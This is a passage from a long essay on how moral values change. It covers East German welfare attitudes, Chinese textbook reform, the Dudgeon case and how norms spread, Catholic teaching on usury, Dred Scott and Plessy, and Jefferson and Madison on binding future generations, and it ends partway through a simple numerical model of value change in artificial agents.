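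The forecast of convergence within 40 years now looks too optimistic. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans still favoured the state more, and on four of the five questions the gap had hardly narrowed since 2002. At the new pace, agreement about who should support the sick would take another 98 years. Among people who had answered in all three years, there was no significant further convergence after 2002, so turnover accounted for most of what little there was. (These straight-line forecasts are fragile. Fifteen years of new data changed some of them by more than a century.)

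Even generational turnover may not soon close the gap between East and West Germans. Germans born in the 1990s who had at least one East German parent were more likely than others their age to want the state to support families and old people, although none of them had lived under communism. Being born in the East made no detectable difference by itself. The sample had fewer than 900 people and three other questions showed no clear effect, but the pattern suggests that parents passed on views they had acquired in East Germany.

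East Germans changed their minds in the 1990s far more than one would expect from the American interviews, probably because they had to get used to a new government, economy and welfare system all at once. Few Americans went through anything comparable between 2006 and 2014, and the questions on which they changed their minds most tended to be ones where circumstances had also changed.

### New textbooks in Chinese high schools

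Communism in East Germany affected schools, jobs, newspapers and families at the same time, so the German results cannot show the effect of schools alone. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) isolated one part of schooling by studying a new politics curriculum for Chinese high schools. The government stated openly that the reform should form "a correct worldview" in students.

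Provinces introduced the new textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, each starting with the students who entered high school that year. Students a year ahead kept the old books until they graduated. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school from 2006 to 2009, in 29 provinces.

The researchers measured the difference between neighbouring year groups in a province that had just switched textbooks, and compared it with the same difference in provinces that had not. Comparing only younger and older students would have mixed the effect of the textbooks with everything else that differed between their years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in officials is 8 points higher in the younger group where the books changed, and 3 points higher where they didn't. The textbooks then account for 5 points. Provinces switched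 when they had trained enough teachers, so the timing wasn't random. But if a province was richer or better governed, that would affect both year groups, so the comparison removes it.

| Subject | Effect of the new curriculum |
|---|---|
| Government officials | More trust in them, and less belief that bribery is common or effective |
| Democracy | More belief that China is democratic, and more doubt about unconstrained democracy |
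| Markets | More doubt about unconstrained free markets |
| National identity | No significant effect |
| Environment | No increase in support for protection; views moved slightly the other way |
| Behaviour | Less investment in stocks and bonds; no significant change in political activity or cooperation with ethnic minorities |

The results on democracy come closest to showing a change in moral interpretation. Students who used the new books were more likely to think that political participation defines democracy, but they were also warier of democracy without limits. Both groups of students knew the word "democracy", but those who used the new books learned a particular interpretation of it. The results on bribery show changes in factual belief.

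Students might have been giving the answers they thought the government wanted. The researchers avoided questions that looked like an exam, and the answers did not fit the pattern they would expect from students reciting official views. The lessons' failure to change views on the environment supports this finding, since students could easily have recited those lessons too. However, Peking University students are an elite group. The survey also reached them only a few years after high school, so it cannot show whether they will hold these views at 40.

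### Why the next generation thinks differently

Persuasion and replacement each explain only some moral change. Replacement seems to account for most of the change on subjects that get little public attention, and on many questions of gender, race and family where adults have already made up their minds. Persuasion can change opinion much faster when an issue becomes prominent and leading figures change sides, as they did over same-sex marriage. Kiley and Vaisey note that the public can attend to only a few issues at a time, which would explain why such rapid changes are rare. Pressman's view is therefore more accurate for marijuana than for same-sex marriage.

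Even where his claim is right, turnover doesn't explain why the young differ from the people they replace. German parents passed on some of the values they had acquired under communism, which slowed the change. The Chinese government used textbooks to create a difference between students born a year apart.

*Roe v. Wade* seems to have had no comparable effect on young Americans' views of abortion. Schools are better placed than courts to shape what young people think. Chinese students studied their politics textbooks for years and had to pass exams on them, while an American child could grow up without reading *Roe*.

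## How rulings spread to other countries

One society's interpretation of a value can reach another through the few people who read foreign court judgments, such as lawyers, campaigners and officials. Some governments have signed treaties that oblige them to obey an international court. Judges who aren't bound by a foreign ruling may still cite it because it persuades them. Campaigners reuse arguments that won in another country, and governments sometimes copy each other to gain standing abroad. All of this happened as countries stopped punishing men for having sex with each other.

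### Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom

In January 1976 police with a drugs warrant searched the Belfast home of Jeffrey Dudgeon, a shipping clerk who campaigned to change Northern Ireland's laws on homosexuality. They took his diaries and letters and questioned him about his sex life for four and a half hours. Under an 1861 Act, anal sex was punishable by up to life imprisonment, even between consenting adults in private. A year later prosecutors decided not to charge him, but he had already complained to Strasbourg.

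England and Wales legalised private sex between men aged 21 or over in 1967, ten years after a government committee under Sir John Wolfenden called private morality "not the law's business". Scotland followed in 1980. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981) recounts how the British government tried to do the same in Northern Ireland. The government published a proposal in 1978. Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party collected nearly 70,000 signatures for a petition to "Save Ulster from Sodomy", and none of the region's 12 MPs publicly supported the change. Yet a poll that January had found people evenly divided on whether to adopt English law on divorce and homosexuality, and an official advisory body thought that few would strongly object. Ministers dropped the plan in 1979, perhaps because they mistook vocal opposition for majority opinion.

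In October 1981 the court held by 15 votes to 4 that the ban violated Dudgeon's right to respect for his private life. Using the reasoning behind the European consensus test, it noted that the great majority of member states no longer punished such acts. Northern Ireland's authorities had also stopped prosecuting men over 21 for private, consensual sex, and nobody had shown that this had harmed moral standards. Northern Ireland changed its law in 1982, according to the Council of Europe's *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom*.

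The Presbyterian Church in Ireland had warned that the public might take legalisation as approval. The judges replied that decriminalisation does not imply approval. That is logically correct, but the American surveys on same-sex marriage suggest that the church was partly right about how people react.

Judge Zekia of Cyprus dissented. He predicted a public outcry if either Cyprus or Northern Ireland changed its law, and wrote that both kept to centuries-old moral standards. But the Cypriot ban he quoted dated from 1929, when Britain ruled the island, and it resembled the Victorian Acts that Dudgeon was challenging. British officials had introduced such bans across the empire long before the Strasbourg court began ruling against them.

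Ireland and Cyprus had similar bans but did not change their laws after *Dudgeon*. Ireland's parliament acted only in 1993, after the court ruled against Ireland in 1988, and Cyprus's parliament acted only in 1998, after a ruling against Cyprus in 1993.

### Did the rest of Europe follow?

Helfer and Voeten (2014), in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change*, tested whether judgments by the European Court of Human Rights against one country changed policy in others. They studied judgments on the rights of gay, bisexual and transgender people. European policies on these matters were becoming more liberal anyway, so they also collected data, for comparison, on similar policies that the judgments had not affected.

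Helfer and Voeten found that a judgment against one country substantially raised the probability of reform across Europe. The effect was especially large where public acceptance of sexual minorities was low, provided that national courts could use Strasbourg's precedents to strike down laws or the government was not ideologically opposed. This makes sense because a parliament whose voters already accept gay people is likely to act without a judgment, while elsewhere a judgment gives judges a legal ground, or willing ministers an excuse, to do something unpopular.

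The comparison works only if both kinds of policy would have followed the same trend without a ruling. That is doubtful, because the court tends to condemn a practice once most of Europe has abandoned it, as in *Dudgeon*. The remaining countries may have been closer to changing that law than to changing laws the court had not yet considered. Rulings could also have an effect on average across Europe without moving the most determined governments, as Ireland and Cyprus show.

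### Judges who borrow by choice

Courts outside Europe do not have to follow the European Court of Human Rights. In 1986, five years after *Dudgeon*, the US Supreme Court upheld laws against gay sex in *Bowers v. Hardwick* without discussing it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the condemnation of homosexual conduct had firm roots in Western civilisation. When the court reversed itself in *Lawrence v. Texas* in 2003, Justice Kennedy cited *Dudgeon* as evidence against that claim. *Dudgeon* was available in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain why the result changed.

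In 2009 the Delhi High Court drew on *Dudgeon*, *Lawrence* and a South African ruling when it ended India's colonial-era ban on gay sex between consenting adults. The Supreme Court restored the ban in 2013 and warned against applying foreign judgments uncritically, but in 2018 it struck the ban down, drawing partly on foreign cases. Judges seem to cite foreign rulings more to support a conclusion than to reach one, although citing many respected courts must make the conclusion easier to defend.

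### From a few campaigners to most governments

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how a standard of conduct spreads among governments, with or without a court. In the first stage, "norm emergence", campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt the standard. After his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, for example, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant pressed governments to treat wounded soldiers and medical staff as neutral, and he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross.

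If enough governments adopt a standard, a "norm cascade" follows. They press the others with praise, criticism and material incentives, and the others begin to imitate them. Many norms never reach the final stage, "internalisation", in which people take the standard for granted and stop debating it.

Women's suffrage is one of the main examples. In the 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, an early meeting for women's rights in New York State, 20 countries gave women the vote. About 48 more did so in the following 20 years. Before 1930, countries acted only under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries gave women the vote even without it. Some of the later countries were newly independent and writing their first constitutions, so part of the acceleration reflects the growing number of states.

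The 20 early adopters were about a third of the countries that existed in 1930. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely begins before a third of all states have joined, though which states join also matters. Britain and France both produced land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 probably counted for more than support from countries without any.

Countries that adopt a norm late may do so without believing in it. Their leaders may want to belong to a group of states or to be well regarded by others. They may also worry about legitimacy at home, because citizens judge a government partly by what other countries say about it.

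By this account, the cascade in Europe had begun before *Dudgeon*, since most Council of Europe members had already legalised gay sex. The judgment forced the United Kingdom to legalise it in Northern Ireland as well. After 1989, former communist countries that wanted to join the Council came under pressure to repeal their bans. Romania did not fully repeal its ban until 2001, eight years after joining.

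### A worldwide idea of the individual

World-society theory gives campaigners a smaller role. In this theory, countries adopt similar laws because they draw on the same worldwide model of a proper society. Frank and Phillips (2013), in *Sex Laws and Sexuality Rights in Comparative and Global Perspectives*, argue that the Second World War discredited models of society built on nation and family, and favoured ones built on humankind and the individual. Sodomy laws had punished sex that could not produce children. As people came to see sexuality as part of who someone is, these laws began to look like violations of that person's rights. The *Dudgeon* judges reasoned this way when they called Dudgeon's sexual life "an essentially private manifestation of the human personality".

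Frank, Camp and Boutcher (2010), in *Worldwide Trends in the Criminal Regulation of Sex, 1945 to 2005*, tested the theory on criminal law. According to *Lingering seeds of the sexual revolution* (2011), a news report on their work, they found, using data from 194 countries, that laws on sodomy and adultery became more relaxed while other sex laws became stricter. Frank and Phillips note that fewer and fewer jurisdictions exempt husbands from the law on rape, as England did until 1991. A shift towards protecting individuals explains both changes, whereas a general loosening of sexual morals would not explain why governments began to punish these husbands.

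The two accounts make different predictions:

| | Norm stages | World society |
|---|---|---|
| Where a new rule comes from | Campaigners who persuade particular governments | A model of the individual that governments share |
| Pace of adoption | Slow, then much faster once about a third of states have joined | Rises as the model spreads, with no fixed threshold |
| Campaign inside the country | Necessary at first, unnecessary later | Seldom necessary |
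| Related laws | Change separately, as campaigners take them up | Change together |

Countries relaxed their adultery laws even though adulterers never had an international movement comparable to the one for gay rights, which favours world-society theory. The stage model better explains the history of suffrage before 1930, when no government gave women the vote until women at home demanded it.

World-society theory also doesn't explain timing well. England, Northern Ireland and Ireland had inherited the same Victorian statutes and belonged to the same worldwide culture, but they legalised gay sex in 1967, 1982 and 1993. Differences in local politics and individual lawsuits explain those dates better. A later "spiral" model of norms, summarised in E-International Relations' *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics*, accordingly attributes change to domestic support and opposition. The theories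 can be combined if a worldwide idea makes an argument persuasive and litigants like Dudgeon determine when a particular government has to answer it.

### Laws that get ahead of opinion

A government that copies a law to please other governments may not share the values behind it, and its citizens may not either. This is a serious objection to most of the evidence on how norms spread, because Frank and colleagues studied laws and Helfer and Voeten studied policies, not what people thought. Strasbourg's judgments even had some of their largest effects where public acceptance was lowest.

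Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in how governments justify themselves. The United States felt it had to explain why it kept land mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary if it had not recognised a norm against them. But an excuse shows only that a government knows what other governments disapprove of. It is weak evidence of whether American officials themselves thought land mines were wrong.

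Public support for a law sometimes grows after it takes effect, as it did in European countries that legalised same-sex marriage. But most of those countries chose to change their own laws, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when a foreign court makes the decision.

Even a law with little public support can matter to the people it protects. Dudgeon said he had lived in fear of blackmail and harassment under a ban that prosecutors no longer enforced against men like him. Repeal removed the legal basis for that fear, whatever his neighbours thought.

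### Countries that go back

Reversals help show how firmly a country has accepted a new interpretation. A government that legalised gay sex only to improve its standing abroad would probably be willing to ban it again once it stopped caring about that standing. If people took the new law for granted, hardly anyone would propose bringing the ban back.

In 2018 a judge in Trinidad and Tobago struck down the country's ban on gay sex, in a case brought by the activist Jason Jones. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal restored the ban by two votes to one, but cut the maximum sentence from 25 years to five. The majority relied on a "savings clause", which protects colonial-era laws from constitutional challenge, and left repeal to Parliament. Judges who thought the ban unjust could have reached the same result, like the English trial judges who reluctantly upheld the marital rape exemption, so the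 ruling is weak evidence about Trinidadian values. The actions of the elected branches are better evidence, because the government chose to appeal and Parliament did not repeal the ban in the seven years between the two rulings. In July 2025 a court in nearby Saint Lucia struck down a similar law.

Mali banned gay sex for the first time in 2024, and Burkina Faso did so in 2025. Military governments had taken power in both countries and broken with France, so they had little to gain from Western approval. This fits the idea that governments adopt norms for the sake of their international standing. The bans also show that a cascade can stop well short of the whole world, since roughly two-thirds of countries allowed gay sex by then. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this, since they accept that norms can be regional and that many never complete the cycle. World-society theory has more difficulty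 explaining countries that move away from the worldwide model.

The Turkish-controlled north of Cyprus repealed Europe's last ban on gay sex in 2014, and opponents of gay rights have since concentrated on other questions. Russia legalised gay sex in 1993, before it joined the Council of Europe, which expelled it in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The following year Russia's supreme court outlawed what it called the international LGBT movement as extremist. Leaving the Council cannot fully explain this crackdown, because Russia had already banned "propaganda" for homosexuality in 2013, while still a member. Hungary, still a member, passed a law in 2025 that allowed police to ban Budapest's Pride march, but tens of thousands marched anyway.

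European courts have meanwhile turned to the recognition of same-sex couples. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that states must offer these couples some form of legal recognition. In November 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that Poland had to recognise the marriage of two men who had wed in Berlin, although EU countries may still refuse to perform such marriages. Under that ruling, a Polish couple who move to Germany and marry there can require Poland to recognise their marriage, though its parliament has not legalised same-sex marriage.

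## How societies keep moral questions open and revise the answers

The EU ruling on Poland settled only part of the dispute over same-sex marriage. Courts and legislatures often leave part of a dispute open, sometimes out of caution and sometimes because the people deciding cannot agree on more. They can do this in several ways, each with drawbacks.

### Ways to decide less

A judge can rule on the narrowest ground that resolves the case, as Lord Mansfield did in Somerset's case. A narrow ruling limits the damage if the judge is wrong, and it lets later judges see more cases before they commit themselves. But people whose questions it leaves open have to wait for another lawsuit. After Mansfield's judgment, Black servants in England still had no ruling on whether their masters could make them work unpaid.

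Officials can also agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that when people in legal disputes disagree about an abstract principle, they tend to look for agreement on something more particular. Suppose three judges want to stop a prison from flogging inmates. One thinks flogging does more harm than good, another thinks it violates human dignity, and the third thinks only that it is too similar to a punishment the court has already banned. All three can sign a short judgment that relies on the earlier case. Sunstein thinks such agreements keep a divided society stable and let people with different beliefs show each other respect.

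The judgment, however, gives little guidance in later cases. If the prison replaces flogging with solitary confinement, the three judges may disagree, and nobody can tell from their earlier ruling who will win. All three could also be wrong, and a judge who never has to defend a principle is less likely to notice the mistake.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein describes how people who write constitutions often agree on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech" or "equality under the law", while disagreeing about particular cases. Leaving the interpretation open allows people to ratify a text together when they could not have agreed on the details, but it gives later judges a great deal of power over what the text means.

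Societies can also keep a moral question open by letting each place answer it for itself, as American states have done on abortion since *Dobbs*. People can then compare the results, and those who dislike the local answer can move if they can afford to, but the rest remain subject to it. Disputes also arise when people cross borders, as happened after James Somerset was brought to London as a slave.

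A legislature can settle a moral question temporarily by passing a law that expires. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder for a trial period of five years. The Act would have expired in 1970 unless both Houses voted to keep it, which they did in December 1969. The time limit probably made it easier for doubtful members to support the trial, but it also meant that either House could have restored hanging by not voting to keep the Act.

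Deadlines can also protect a bad practice. The US Constitution prohibited Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it didn't allow that clause to be amended before then. Congress's ban took effect on the first day it could, but by then traders had brought in tens of thousands more Africans.

Societies can replace a binding answer to a moral question by amending a constitution or overruling a precedent. Three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment to the US Constitution, so 13 of the 50 can block one. Overruling a Supreme Court precedent takes only five justices. This lower threshold makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also makes good rulings easier to lose and gives people less reason to rely on any ruling.

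### The Catholic ban on usury

"Usury" now means charging excessive interest, but in the medieval Catholic Church it meant making any profit on a loan. According to John T. Noonan's *Development in Moral Doctrine* (1993), popes, bishops and theologians taught from at least 1150 to 1550 that this was a mortal sin. In 1311 the Council of Vienne declared that anyone who stubbornly denied it was a sin should be punished as a heretic.

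The church's ban on lending at interest grew over time. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Usury* (1912), early Christian writers objected mainly to taking interest from the poor, and for centuries church law mostly applied the ban only to clergy.

*Usury and Interest* (Advent, 2024) sets out the philosophical basis that Thomas Aquinas gave the ban on usury in the thirteenth century. Aquinas argued that money, like wine, is used up when someone uses it. A lender who wants the money back plus a fee for its use is therefore selling the same thing twice, like a merchant who charges for a bottle of wine and then charges again for drinking it. His argument rested on the principle that a fair exchange leaves both sides with equal value.

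That principle also allowed exceptions. If lending costs the lender something, getting back only the sum lent leaves him worse off. Theologians called such costs "extrinsic titles" because they came from the lender's circumstances and not from the loan itself. The two most important were losses the loan caused and profits the lender gave up to make it. In *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas allowed lenders to agree on compensation for a loss but not for forgone profit, because a lender should not sell something he does not yet have and may never get.

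Elsewhere Aquinas wrote that someone who steals the seed from a sown field owes the farmer something, though less than the full harvest. On that reasoning, a chance of profit has value, so a lender who gives up an even chance of earning 100 ducats has lost something worth perhaps 50. Advent argues that later theologians built on this idea. In the seventeenth century, Cardinal Juan de Lugo allowed lenders to charge for forgone profit on three conditions: the loan had to be the real cause of the lost profit, the charge could not exceed what that profit was worth, and the lender could not demand it at the start. In the eighteenth century, Alphonsus Liguori extended this permission even to professional moneylenders who would otherwise have gone into honest trade.

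Many people simply ignored the ban or found ways around it, according to Jiménez Muñoz (2008). Some investors bought an annuity, which paid them a yearly income. Bankers exchanged money between two cities and back at rates they had fixed beforehand, so that they knew their profit in advance. The most ingenious device was the "triple contract", which combined three lawful agreements. Here it is with invented numbers, for an investor who puts 1,000 ducats into someone else's business:

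| Agreement | The investor's 1,000 ducats | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | At risk | 100 expected |
| The partner guarantees the capital for 30 | Safe | 70 expected |
| The partner swaps the uncertain profit for a fixed sum | Safe | 50 guaranteed |

The investor ends up in the same position as someone who has lent 1,000 ducats at 5%. Noonan reports that theologians reassessed such contracts by comparing them with credit arrangements they already accepted, and that they began to take seriously the experience of bankers who were otherwise decent Christians. He thinks the change was largely complete by the end of the sixteenth century, although the Church did not formally acknowledge it until the nineteenth.

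### Rome avoids a final answer

In the 1740s a dispute in Italy over one such contract reached Pope Benedict XIV. In *Vix pervenit*, his 1745 letter to the Italian bishops, he explained that he had asked his advisers for a fixed teaching on usury rather than a judgment on the contract, because they lacked the documents to judge it. He therefore stated the principle and left the case undecided, which is the opposite of what the judges Sunstein describes do.

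Benedict XIV wrote that any gain from the loan itself was usury, even if the gain was small, the borrower was rich or the money went into a profitable business. He accepted extrinsic titles (grounds for payment separate from the loan itself) and other kinds of contract, but warned Christians not to assume that one of these would always be available. Anyone who wanted a return first had to find out whether there was a legitimate ground for it.

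Roman officials began to take a different approach in 1830, when priests asked how to treat penitents who lent at the legal rate of interest. The Holy Office, which supervised doctrine, answered that confessors should not disturb them. Later replies gave the same answer, on condition that the lenders would obey any future ruling from Rome. Roman officials thus permitted the practice without declaring it right. In 1836 the Holy Office extended the reach of the old principle by stating that *Vix pervenit* applied to the whole Church, although in the same decade it told priests not to enforce that principle.

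This spared ordinary lenders a crisis of conscience and let the Church avoid admitting a mistake, but it left Catholics without an explanation. The Catholic Encyclopedia noted in 1912 that the Holy See lent its own funds at interest but had still not issued a doctrinal decree on the subject.

The 1917 code of church law kept the rule that a loan by itself does not justify profit, but allowed interest at the legal rate unless it was clearly excessive. Canon Law Made Easy's *What Does the Church Say About Usury* (2014) explains that the 1983 code dropped this provision. The 1983 code requires church administrators to pay the interest on their loans on time.

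### Did the value change, or only its application?

Noonan thinks the Church replaced the principle that a loan gives no right to profit with one that judges the lender's situation instead of the loan. He concedes that the old rule formally stands, since a lender still needs a legitimate title to profit, but everyone now assumes that the title exists.

Cardinal Avery Dulles saw no reversal in the Church's teaching on usury when he reviewed a later book by Noonan in *Development or Reversal* (First Things). He argued that the Bible restricted usury to stop the rich from exploiting the destitute, and that the Church clarified how the same teaching applied when lenders began to finance trade and industry. Advent likewise finds that later theologians accepted Aquinas's argument and disagreed only about which charges it allowed.

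Catholic sources have disagreed about whether lenders may charge interest if they would otherwise have kept the money in a locked box, and so give up no profit by lending it. Cardinal Jozef-Ernest van Roey, whose 1903 dissertation Advent discusses, argued that modern capitalism gives almost everyone a chance to invest and so a claim to interest, but he excluded people who had no intention of investing. The Catholic Encyclopedia held that anyone could charge interest, because a fair price depends on how useful a thing generally is, and money had become generally useful for earning more. Catholic Answers' *Interest Monetary* reports that, in practice, the Church now permits moderate interest without asking whether the lender lost anything.

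Economic change explains much of the shift in Catholic teaching on interest, but not all of it. Money had few profitable uses in a twelfth-century village, while by 1900 anyone near a bank could earn a return. But Europe already had banks, stock exchanges and large public debts in 1745, when Benedict XIV held that neither a moderate rate nor a productive use of the loan excused interest. The Church now accepts interest if the rate is moderate.

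The underlying value, that nobody should profit unfairly from another person's need, seems to have survived, as Dulles argues, but the Church changed its interpretation of what that value requires, as Noonan argues. It is hard to call this change a mere clarification, because a theologian who publicly defended the 1917 code's position in 1311 would have risked trial for heresy.

### Dred Scott and Plessy

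The Catholic Church revised its teaching on usury so slowly that it never had to overrule itself openly. In Dred Scott v. Sandford (1857), the US Supreme Court tried to end the much more bitter dispute over slavery with one ruling.

Dred Scott, an enslaved man in Missouri, sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live in Illinois and in a northern territory, both of which prohibited slavery. Congress had long managed the national argument over slavery by allowing it in some territories and banning it in others. The justices could have left that arrangement in place by holding that Missouri law governed Scott's status after his return. Instead, Chief Justice Roger Taney held in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* that Black Americans could not be citizens of the United States and that Congress had no power to keep slavery out of the territories.

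The Dred Scott ruling barred Congress from any compromise over slavery in the territories and declared the main aim of the new Republican Party unconstitutional. Abraham Lincoln accepted that the judgment bound Scott, but said his party would do what it could to have the court overrule it. In 1862, with Lincoln as president, Congress ignored the decision and banned slavery in the territories. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and in 1868 the Fourteenth made everyone born in the country a citizen.

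The Dred Scott ruling of 1857 lasted only 11 years, but it took a civil war to undo it. When the Court ruled, 15 of the 31 states allowed slavery, and any eight states could block a constitutional amendment. Three-quarters of the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, partly because Congress had made ratification a condition for readmitting the defeated Southern states.

*Plessy v. Ferguson* lasted much longer. In 1892 a citizens' committee in New Orleans challenged Louisiana's segregation law by arranging for Homer Plessy to be arrested in a whites-only railway carriage. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1896, seven to one. The majority held that separate carriages were compatible with the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equality, and that if Black people saw segregation as a badge of inferiority, this was their own interpretation. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented,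 arguing that everyone knew the purpose of the law was to keep Black people away from white passengers. He and the majority both accepted equality as a value but disagreed about what it required.

Unlike *Dred Scott*, *Plessy* left the question to the states, which remained free to prohibit segregation. But Southern states were stripping most Black citizens of the vote, so the people who suffered from segregation could do little to change it, and for them the question was closed until *Brown* in 1954, 58 years later.

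Before they attacked *Plessy* directly, lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, weakened it by arguing that states with separate facilities had to make them equal. In 1938 the Supreme Court held that Missouri could not send a Black applicant to another state for a legal education when it offered white students one at home. In 1950 it ruled that a new law school for Black students in Texas was not equal to the University of Texas, partly because it lacked the university's reputation and influential graduates. These exceptions made the rule almost impossible for any new separate school to satisfy, as exceptions eventually did with the rule on usury.

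*Dred Scott* angered a party that soon won the presidency, while *Plessy* mainly harmed people whom the Southern states kept from voting. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that how long a wrong ruling lasts depends more on the power of the people it harms than on how bad it is.

### Jefferson and Madison on binding the next generation

An expiry date on every law would at least have made legislators vote on segregation again. Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister to France, had proposed something like this in September 1789. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not encumber it for those who come later, and he wrote that the dead have no rights over it.

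Thomas Jefferson calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any given moment would be dead within about 18 years and 8 months. After that, most of those who had agreed to a law would be gone. He rounded the figure up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should lapse by then.

He expected the objection that each generation can repeal any law it dislikes. He replied that the power to repeal a law is not as good as an expiry date, because factions, bribery and legislators' private interests can stop a majority from using it.

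Madison answered in February 1790. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises one of his arguments, that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. The War of Independence, for example, left later Americans with debts but also with a country. In his letter, reprinted by the University of Chicago Press, Madison also warned that regular expiry would cause disorder. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, people would have less reason to work steadily towards distant goals, and the uncertainty would mainly benefit the shrewd.

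Madison concluded that the living give "tacit assent" to any law they do not actively oppose. He added that majority rule depends on such assent, since no newcomer to a society formally agrees to obey the majority.

Madison's practical objections are strong, but his idea of tacit assent is weaker. Nearly one in five people in the United States in 1790 were enslaved. They could not safely object to the Constitution, so their silence was no evidence that they agreed to it.

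Jefferson's rule would not have helped them much either. An expiry date makes a society decide again, but it doesn't make the process for deciding any fairer. Under a 19-year limit, Louisiana's legislators would have had to renew the segregation law several times before 1954, but nearly all the voters who elected them would have been white. The Fourteenth Amendment would have expired in 1887, when white supremacists were back in power across the South, and it might never have been adopted again.

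### Progress, drift or interests

It is tempting to describe any long revision that ends at our own views as progress. Noonan compares usury with three other changes in Catholic teaching, which did not all go in the same direction:

| Subject | Earlier principle | Principle that replaced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usury | A loan gives no right to profit | Judge the lender, not the loan | Profit on loans became lawful |
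| Marriage | No marriage can be dissolved | Keeping the faith matters more than keeping a human relationship | Some second marriages became lawful |
| Slavery | War gives a right to enslave, and owners also own a slave's children | In Christ there is neither slave nor free | Slavery became sinful |
| Religion | Error has no rights | Faith must be free | Persecuting heretics went from a duty to a wrong |

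Noonan points out that each replacement principle was already part of Christian teaching. He thinks the Church came to prefer these principles through experience, including centuries of religious persecution and the success of religious freedom in America. As a Catholic, he judges the changes by whether they are consistent with Christ. But in a tradition with as many principles as Christianity, people can probably find one to support almost any change, so a precedent does not show that the change was an improvement.

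The Church's practice on usury became steadily more permissive for centuries, even though *Vix pervenit* reaffirmed the strict theory. This does not look like moral change without direction, in which reversals should be about as common as extensions.

Adaptation to interests explains usury better. A commercial economy needed credit, and merchants and rulers both gained from a looser rule. Adaptation also partly explains the Church's change on slavery. According to Noonan, the Church rejected slavery decisively only after other people had fought it and governments had abolished it. In 1866 the Holy Office still held that buying and selling slaves was not against natural law. Pope Leo XIII condemned slavery in 1890, two years after Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it, when there were few Catholic slave owners left who might object. Dulles objects that popes had been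 condemning the enslavement of conquered peoples since 1435. The record is mixed, as he says, but those popes did not condemn slavery itself.

A change can be right even when it serves powerful interests. Bankers gained from the new view of usury, but so did a weaver who could now borrow openly to buy a loom. We have to judge the reasons for a change separately from the motives of the people who wanted it.

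The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend the idea of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that one important kind is inclusion, in which people extend equal moral concern to groups they used to exclude. On their account, humans evolved to respond flexibly to their surroundings, so people who feel safe and prosperous can become more inclusive. They consider this progress fragile because perceived threats from outsiders tend to make people exclude others again, even when politicians have invented the threats.

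A sceptic can reply that this definition assumes that inclusion is good. People who value inclusion will call a more inclusive society better, just as a medieval bishop would have called the decline of persecution a change for the worse. Explaining why societies become more inclusive, as Buchanan and Powell do, does not show that inclusion is good.

Anderson's test of how people arrived at a new norm avoids this problem. It still rests on the moral judgment that those affected should have a say, but it can count against recent changes as well as for them. Black men in the South voted in large numbers after the Civil War and helped to write new state constitutions. By the time of *Plessy*, white Southerners had driven many of them from the polls with violence and fraud, and had begun to disenfranchise the rest by law. White politicians justified this partly by presenting Black voters and Black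 men as a danger, which fits Buchanan and Powell's account of regression. The segregation laws were newer than the rights they undermined, but Anderson's test counts against them because white legislators had made them by shutting out the people who would have objected.

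## Modelling value change in artificial agents

White Southerners born after *Plessy* grew up with segregation as the settled rule, while their grandparents could remember Black men voting and holding office. In cases like this, a court ruling, people's beliefs about one another and the arrival of a new generation all affect moral values at once. A small model helps show how these factors combine and which of them an artificial agent might need.

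### A small model of a ruling

The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. Its main assumption is that perceived norms can change within weeks while attitudes take years, as surveys suggest.

Each agent has an attitude, *A*, which measures from 0 to 100 how far it favours a new interpretation. It also has a perceived norm, *N*, which is its estimate of how far others favour it. An institution announces a verdict, *V*, worth 100 if it adopts the interpretation and 0 if it rejects it. When the ruling comes, perceived norms jump towards the verdict:

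Change in *N* = *t*(*V* − *N*)

Here *t* is how much agents trust the institution as a guide to what others think. In each year after that, agents find out more about what others really think, and their own attitudes drift towards the norm they perceive:

Change in *N* = *s*(average *A* − *N*)

Change in *A* = *p*(*N* − *A*)

Each year, newcomers also replace a share *r* of the agents and adopt the perceived norm as their own attitude. The average attitude therefore moves a share *c* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*p* of the way to the perceived norm each year.

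Suppose both averages start at 40, the ruling is favourable and *t* is 0.2. The perceived norm jumps by 0.2 × 60, or 12 points, to 52. If *p* and *r* are both 2%, *c* is about 4%. What happens next depends on *s*, the speed at which people discover what others think:

| Years after the ruling | Norm, *s* = 0.3 | Attitude, *s* = 0.3 | Norm, *s* = 0.05 | Attitude, *s* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
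| 0 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 48.4 | 40.5 | 51.4 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 50.9 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 49.5 | 42.0 |
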